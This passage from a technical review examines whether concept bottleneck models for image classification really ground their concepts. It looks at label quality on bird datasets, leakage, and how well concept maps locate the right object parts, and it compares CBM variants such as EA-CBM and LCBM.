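That detector learned from natural photographs, whereas Elements consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds. The 0.04 therefore shows how completely accuracy can hide a failure, but it is a poor estimate of how often VLG-CBM's concepts fail on birds or household objects. The proposed warning sign, a correlation between labelling errors and embeddings, also needs caution. The average correlation was slightly lower for Grounding DINO (0.142) than for CLIP (0.152) or DINOv3 (0.155), although the model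 trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst with the correct rule. The training methods also differ, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the proposal, but such small differences in correlation are evidently not enough to choose a labelling model.

### What bird accuracy is made of

Real photographs with human labels should be a fairer test, and CUB is the usual choice. Most CBMs trained on CUB use Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on 84% when only the annotators' most certain answers count.

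A detector that reported exactly what annotators saw in each photograph would thus score about 82% against the species labels. The CBM in the audit scored 94.8%. To score that far above 82%, a model has to predict the features typical of a species even when the photograph doesn't show them. Very high concept accuracy on CUB is therefore partly a sign that the model recognised the species first and predicted the concepts from it, the reverse of the order a contribution chart suggests.

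The audit also tested how well the concepts alone identify a species by giving classifiers the human labels for each photograph and no image. These classifiers reached at most 37.5% accuracy, while CBMs usually exceed 70%. This large gap needs an explanation, although 37.5% is not a ceiling. A single annotator labelled each photograph, with some mistakes, and a yes-or-no label discards differences of degree that an image network can legitimately use.

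To find the source of the extra information, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They then froze the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

| What a concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| One 33 × 33 patch | 90.4% | 42.8% |
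| One 17 × 17 patch | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| One 9 × 9 patch | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| One 33 × 33 patch, also trained on species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Going from the whole picture to 33 × 33 patches lowered concept accuracy by about 5 points and species accuracy by about 29. Much of the species information in the scores was apparently not needed to predict the concepts. Training the concept scores on the species task as well raised species accuracy by 12 points and lowered concept accuracy by 20. Swapping the network can change more than the patch size, so the 5- and 29-point drops may not be due to patch size alone. The figures also come from one dataset. Using small patches doesn't guarantee that a score depends on the right patch.

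A standard concept score is the product of the length of the concept's weight vector, the length of the image's embedding, and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine reflects how well the image matches the concept. In a standard CBM on CUB, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and fixing both at 1 cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. An image with a long embedding can therefore activate many concepts at once, which can produce several long bars in the same chart. Standardising each concept over the training set doesn't remove this effect, because it rescales concepts, not images.

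### Sparsity, filters and ratings

A final layer with fewer weights per class is less able to use meaningless concepts, because undoing a random mixture generally takes many weights. This fits the earlier ImageNet result, where random concepts lost much of their accuracy at an NEC of 5, though they kept it on CUB. But sparsity can't fix a concept that has learned the wrong thing. If a class uses a single concept called "boat" and that concept detects water, the explanation is easy to inspect but still wrong.

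Oikarinen and colleagues also drop neurons that don't match CLIP's scores closely enough. They set the threshold by hand at 0.45, on a similarity measure that runs from −1 to 1 and emphasises high activations. The filter removes concepts that the image network can't represent, but it can't detect CLIP's mistakes, since a neuron that perfectly reproduces mistaken "boat" scores gets a similarity of 1.

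Human ratings don't depend on CLIP in this way. In the Mechanical Turk task, three people rated how well the name fitted each of the Label-free CBM's 4,505 concepts. The concepts averaged 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for an ordinary network's neurons. Raters agreed that the concept's name fitted in 76.4% of ratings and disagreed in 13.5%. For the ordinary neurons, they agreed in 65.2%. Four of the researchers repeated the task on a sample without knowing which model each neuron came from. Their averages were lower, at 3.66 and 3.30, but the Label-free CBM again scored higher.

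These ratings are evidence that most names fit the images that activate a concept most strongly. But for each concept, raters saw only the top ten of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The false "hat" activation on the strainer was 2.7 standard deviations above average. If activations were normally distributed, about 170 validation images would score higher, so raters would never see an error of this size. Raters could also approve the name of a "boat" concept that responds to water, if its top ten images happened to show boats at sea.

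Rao and colleagues ran a similar study for DN-CBM. They grouped concepts by how closely each dictionary vector matched the text vector of its name. They then showed people each concept's top images from three datasets and asked whether the images had anything in common and, if so, whether the name described it. DN-CBM's concepts did better on both questions than individual CLIP neurons. Concepts that matched their names poorly often had images with nothing in common, and some had consistent images but the wrong name.

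Wrong names can come from gaps in the vocabulary. Two DN-CBM concepts were named "bridges", and Rao and colleagues changed the vocabulary without changing the concepts. When they added longer phrases, the names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they instead removed the word "bridges", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively.

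DN-CBM's result was more modest on a set of scene photographs with human attribute labels. Its concepts had an overlap score of 18.3, while CLIP's direct scores for the attribute names had 22.0.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because concept lists are almost never complete. A model without "scales" on its list, for example, can't reliably recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. A strictly leak-free model with an incomplete list therefore has to be inaccurate, and few people would use it.

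In the main experiment, a leak-free CBM with only 22 concepts identified 47.6% of the birds in CUB. A hybrid model with the same concepts and 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73.3%. The hybrid's named concepts scored 93.7 for accuracy and the leak-free model's scored 93.9, on a scale where 50 is chance. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five largest weights for a class, compared with 4.45 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point.

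The hybrid model had this property because it was trained with an extra loss, which replaces all the concept activations with their true values and penalises the model if it then predicts the wrong class. Without this loss, the overlap was only 2.01, and Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding usefully to interventions. For leakage to count as "benign", the extra information has to make up for what the concept list lacks and stay separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes. The paper treats reliance on spurious correlations as a legitimate worry but leaves it aside as a general problem of deep learning.

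The argument is convincing for accuracy and interventions, but for local explanations it matters a great deal where the additional information goes. In the hybrid model, a chart can show the 500 unnamed activations as one bar, so the reader sees how much of the decision has no explanation. The gulls' leaked information is inside the bar called "yellow bill", where the reader can't find it. The agreement on the five largest weights doesn't rule out a large unexplained share, because the unnamed activations could still supply most of a logit through many small contributions. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign, but want its source identified before anyone credits the accuracy to the concepts.

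### Reading one chart

What the bars in image A's chart mean depends on how the bird model got its concepts.

- If the model's accuracy is the only argument for its concept names, a reader should ask for the accuracy of a model with the same number of random concepts and the same NEC. Only the difference between the two supports the names.
- If the labels describe species, the bar for webbed feet may mean "resembles a species with such feet". That is still evidence for "Waterbird", but it doesn't show that the feet are visible in the photograph.
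- If the concepts come from another dataset, a large d is a reason to distrust every bar until someone has checked a sample of activations by hand.
- If CLIP or a detector supplied the labels, the most useful test images show the usual companion without the concept, such as lakes without birds for "webbed feet". The sample should include moderate activations as well as the highest ones.
- If setting concepts to their true values makes predictions worse on validation images, leakage is a likely cause. The length of the bar is then not a measure of how much the feet mattered.

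## Does a concept respond to the right part of the image?

In the invented averages for landbirds, 0.64 of the shift towards "Waterbird" came through the webbed feet concept, because the water raised its activation. A chart can therefore show only bird parts even when the water influences the prediction.

A contribution score doesn't show which part of the photograph a concept responds to, because it is a single number for the whole photograph. To find out where an activation comes from, researchers can cover part of the photograph and see which activations change, or build the model to produce a map of where each concept activates.

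### Covering one part of a bird

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, took the first option. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present, and argue that the concept's activation should depend only on those pixels. In CUB photographs, they blacked out the area around one body part, except for pixels closer to another part. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they blacked out whole objects. They then compared how much covering a concept's own region changed its prediction with how much covering an unrelated concept's region did.

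| Model and images | Average change, own region covered | Average change, unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Ordinary CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

For birds, covering the right part had almost the same effect as covering a wrong one. In one example, the model's prediction of the tail's colour didn't change when a black patch hid the tail. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model predicts the colour from the head and body. The difference was larger for everyday scenes, but covering an unrelated object still had two-thirds of the effect of covering the right one.

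A small change when an unrelated region is hidden suggests that a concept responds to the right region only if hiding the right region causes a larger change. ProbCBM, a variant that represents each concept as a probability distribution, changed by only 0.007 when an unrelated bird part was hidden and by only 0.008 when the right part was hidden, so its concepts can't depend much on the right part.

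The problem also appeared when the training data offered no shortcuts. Raman and colleagues generated images in which each position holds a triangle or a square, independently of the other positions. Seven-layer networks learned every concept perfectly, yet specially computed changes to pixels outside a concept's region could shift its prediction by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such pixel patterns don't occur in real photographs, so this test doesn't show that outside pixels usually affect a concept's prediction.

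Species-level labels are a likely reason that bird concepts respond to the wrong part of the image, because a model that recognises a species from its head can predict the label for its tail. Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each concept score depends on a single 33 × 33 patch. When they trained it on species-level labels, most concepts for the body, wings and tail scored highest on the head. Head concepts peaked on the correct part 4.4 times as often as body concepts did. Results were more balanced across parts when they used labels for individual photographs.

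### High CLIP scores for missing parts

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* tests whether CLIP's scores reflect the presence of a part or only its association with a class. For each part, the paper compares images of a class that normally has it, some with the part visible and some without, and images of a second class that never has it.

| Images | Average score, part visible | Average score, same class, part not visible | Average score, other class | Failure rate |
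|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonuMAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often a group of images without the part scored higher than the group with it. Random scores would fail 50% of the time, and CLIP did no better than that on birds. Changing the class lowered the average bird score by nearly 3 points, while hiding the part made almost no difference. A high CLIP score for "webbed feet" may therefore mean little more than "a kind of bird that has webbed feet". The comparison is imperfect because the images with missing parts include more close-ups, which the researchers think raise the scores.

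Their remedy, CHILI, uses the structure of CLIP's image network. Most of the image embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each combination of image patch i, layer l and attention head h (a component that gathers information from the patches). Multiplying each vector by the concept's text vector splits the score in the same way:

S = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

The term ε collects the contributions from the rest of the network. CHILI first filters out isolated high values, which tend to hold information about the whole image. It then compares each head's map with outlines of the concepts in training images and gives the head a weight w between 0 and 1 that grows with the overlap. CHILI splits the score into an object part, w × A, and a context part, (1 − w) × A, and the CBM uses only the object part. This requires outlines but no retraining of CLIP.

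The ability to tell visible parts from missing ones improved slightly. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on monuments and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each dataset. The gain may be small partly because the weights apply to heads rather than to places in the image. The object score still adds up every patch, including any patches of water, and only reduces the influence of heads that overlap poorly with the outlines on average.

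### How a map becomes a contribution

An ordinary CBM averages an image's features over all positions before it computes the concepts. A spatial CBM computes the concepts first, so it can show where each activation came from. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, use a simple version of this design in their Evidence-Aligned CBM (EA-CBM):

1. An image network divides the photograph into a grid and computes a list of features F(p) for each position p.
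2. A filter w_c for concept c turns each list into one number, e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c. These numbers form the concept map.
3. The average of the map over all N positions is the concept's raw activation, z_c.
4. The model standardises z_c with its training mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and multiplies the result by the class weight.

Every step after the features is linear, so the contribution to class i is a sum over positions:

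contribution of c = Σ_p W_ic × (e_c(p) − μ_c) / (N × σ_c)

In image A of the invented bird model, webbed feet had an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.9, which gave a contribution of 1.35. Suppose the map has only four positions, and μ and σ are both 1.

| Position | Map value | Share of the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feet | 4 | 0.675 |
| Body | 1 | 0 |
| Water on the left | 3 | 0.450 |
| Water on the right | 2 | 0.225 |
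| Average or total | 2.5 | 1.35 |

Half of the contribution comes from positions that show water, although the chart would list all of it under "webbed feet". The body's share is zero because its map value equals the training average.

Averaging also removes the location before the final layer. The classifier receives 2.5 whether the high values are on the feet or on the lake, so this design doesn't force the map to be high in the right place. Without any training on regions, EA-CBM's maps peaked near the right bird part in only 17.8% of cases.

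### Four ways to train the maps

Two of the spatial models need no human concept labels because they learn from CLIP. SALF-CBM, introduced in *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025), relies on CLIP's tendency to focus on whatever is inside a red circle. Benou and Riklin Raviv draw the circle at each of 49 grid positions, record CLIP's score for every concept, and train the model's concept maps to match these scores. The rest of the photograph stays visible, so CLIP's score for a circled patch of lake can still depend on the duck beside it.

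Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, cut the photograph into patches and have CLIP score each one separately, so that a patch's surroundings don't affect its score. Their model, LCBM, also learns a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each concept. A training penalty makes the concept's activation depend more on the positions that resemble its prototype. Very small patches worked less well, probably because they rarely show which body part they belong to.

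SL-CBM (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) learns from labels that list the concepts in each image but not their positions. A further penalty encourages sparse maps. The model then combines the maps with a summary of the whole image, so its activations are not simple averages and the exact split above doesn't apply.

EA-CBM uses the most supervision. Besides concept labels, it needs outlines, boxes or points for the parts in training images. Yan and colleagues add three losses:

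- The features inside a part's region must match that concept's filter better than the filters of other concepts.
- The map, without its constant b_c, should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Obscuring the region must lower the activation more than obscuring another part of the same object.

The papers measure location differently, so the numbers in the next table can't be compared between rows. Each row gives the model's result and the best competing result in the same paper.

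| Model | Human labels beyond the class | Measure of location | Location result | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALF-CBM | None | Overlap between class maps and object outlines, ImageNet | 58.3%, against 55.8% | 75.3%, against 74.4% |
| LCBM | None | Highlighted area includes the right part, CUB | 72.4%, against 65.3% | 75.2%, against 76.5% |
| SL-CBM | Concepts in each image | Share of the highlighted area inside the concept's outline, RIVAL-10 | 44.6%, against 39.3% | 99.1%, against 98.7% |
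| EA-CBM | Concepts in each image and their regions | Map's peak is near the right part, CUB | 98.4%, against 56.2% | 86.0%, against 85.6% |

SALF-CBM's result provides little evidence about object parts. For that test, Benou and Riklin Raviv replaced the concepts with phrases such as "An image of a goose", so the maps were tested only on locating whole objects. With its normal concepts, the model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the Label-free CBM on ImageNet and Places365, and equally accurate on CUB.

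LCBM's gain on birds may come partly from highlighting larger areas. Its maps covered 51% of the correct bounding box, compared with 38% for the Label-free CBM, but the overlap measure that penalises excess area rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%. The improvement was much clearer on photographs of cars, where 71.6% of the highlighted areas included the right part, up from 38.3%. Jeon and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts with the largest contributions were present in the bird photographs. By this check, they were present in 76.6% of cases for LCBM and 44.7% for the Label-free CBM.

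The evidence for SL-CBM is mixed. On the standard overlap measure, it scored slightly below CSS, an earlier CLIP-based model (16.2% against 17.1%). When Yan and colleagues retested it on six datasets, its maps peaked near the right part in 24% to 67% of cases. On five of the six, it did worse than every compared model that used ordinary concept labels and had no built-in maps. However, Zhang and colleagues report that on CUB, replacing predicted concepts with their true values improved SL-CBM's predictions but worsened those of two other CBMs.

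EA-CBM has by far the strongest result, though the measure is lenient. A hit only requires the right part to be within a 90 × 90 window around the peak, which covers 16% of the image. Without the region losses, EA-CBM scored 17.8% on the same measure, so the gain comes from the region training. Across six datasets, that training lowered class accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The main drawback is that people have to mark regions in the training images, though a small number of marked images may be enough. With regions marked in only 200 of the 3,994 bird photographs used for training, the hit rate was still 81.7%. However, a model can locate a concept correctly and still misjudge it, for example by getting the colour wrong. EA-CBM's mean average precision for bird concepts, which measures how well the activations rank photographs with a concept above those without it, was only 32%,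 the highest of all the models tested.

Comparisons between models also depend on which heatmap method researchers use for models that don't produce their own maps. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ranks six CBMs by how much of each heatmap falls in the right region, using three heatmap methods. The average correlation between the three rankings (1 means identical, 0 means no relation) was 0.62 on one dataset but only 0.16 on CUB and 0.10 on Pascal-Part. All three methods show that models can predict concepts accurately but locate them poorly. However, a small lead under one method is weak evidence that a model locates concepts better than another.

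### What a map can't prove

A contribution can be split exactly over the positions of the features, but not over the pixels. In a vision transformer, every layer mixes information between patches, so the features at the bird's feet can contain information about the lake, and vice versa. A high value at one position may therefore be partly due to what the image shows at another.

Yan and colleagues found direct evidence of this gap. They trained a version of EA-CBM with only the first two region losses, and its maps peaked near the right bird part 98.2% of the time. But removing that part lowered the concept's activation more than removing other areas of the bird in only 66.6% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. Adding the third loss raised this figure to 96.1% and left the location score almost unchanged at 98.4%. So two models can have equally convincing maps but differ greatly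 in how much their concepts depend on the highlighted parts.

LCBM's removal test is harder to interpret. On CUB, blacking out the correct part left the concept's score at 79% of its original value for LCBM, compared with 87% for the Label-free CBM and 90% for VLG-CBM. The scores pass through a sigmoid, which turns even a neutral activation of 0 into 0.5, so the 79% is not the share of evidence that came from elsewhere in the image. The test also doesn't compare these results with the effect of covering a different region.

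Saralajew and colleagues limited each score to one small patch of the image, which removes the uncertainty about where the information came from. Their tail concepts still peaked on the head. A map can therefore locate the source of an activation exactly and show that the concept responds to the wrong part of the image, which is useful for diagnosis.

Maps can also suggest why a model misclassified a particular photograph. SALF-CBM classified a traffic light as a parking meter, and Benou and Riklin Raviv found that the most active concepts in the region of the lights were mostly about signs. When they increased "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region, the prediction became correct. However, the final layer receives only the pooled values, so if the pooling is a plain average, the same increase in an equally large patch of sky would have had the same effect. The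 correction shows that increasing these two concepts changes the class, but it doesn't test whether it matters where they are increased. Benou and Riklin Raviv also attribute the error to street-related features elsewhere in the picture, but they did not change those features.

### Testing the scene directly

Of these results, only the traffic light involves an error caused by the scene, and it is a single case with an untested explanation. The bird experiments of Raman and colleagues cover other bird parts, not the background. Their COCO experiment comes closer because it covers accompanying objects, but it measures changes in concepts rather than wrong classes. The CLIP test compares images with and without a part, and LCBM's removal test covers only the correct region.

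Even EA-CBM's removal test leaves out the background. Yan and colleagues place the comparison areas at least 95% inside the object, which is a sensible way to check whether a concept responds to the wrong part of the object. But a "webbed feet" concept that responds to both feet and water could pass, because the test doesn't remove the water. The loss that suppresses the map outside the marked region should reduce this reliance on water but can't rule it out, since the features at the feet may already contain information about the water.

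A direct test could place the same cut-out bird from Waterbirds or TravelingBirds on lake and forest backgrounds, run a spatial CBM on both images, and compare the maps for "webbed feet" inside and outside the bird's outline. If the map changes only outside the outline, the concept is responding to the water where it appears, and the map shows this. If it changes inside the outline, where the pixels are identical, the background has affected the bird's own features, and the map of the lake photograph alone would have wrongly suggested that the concept was responding to the feet. For the invented landbirds, this test would show how much of the 0.64 a map can reveal and how much requires a background swap to detect.
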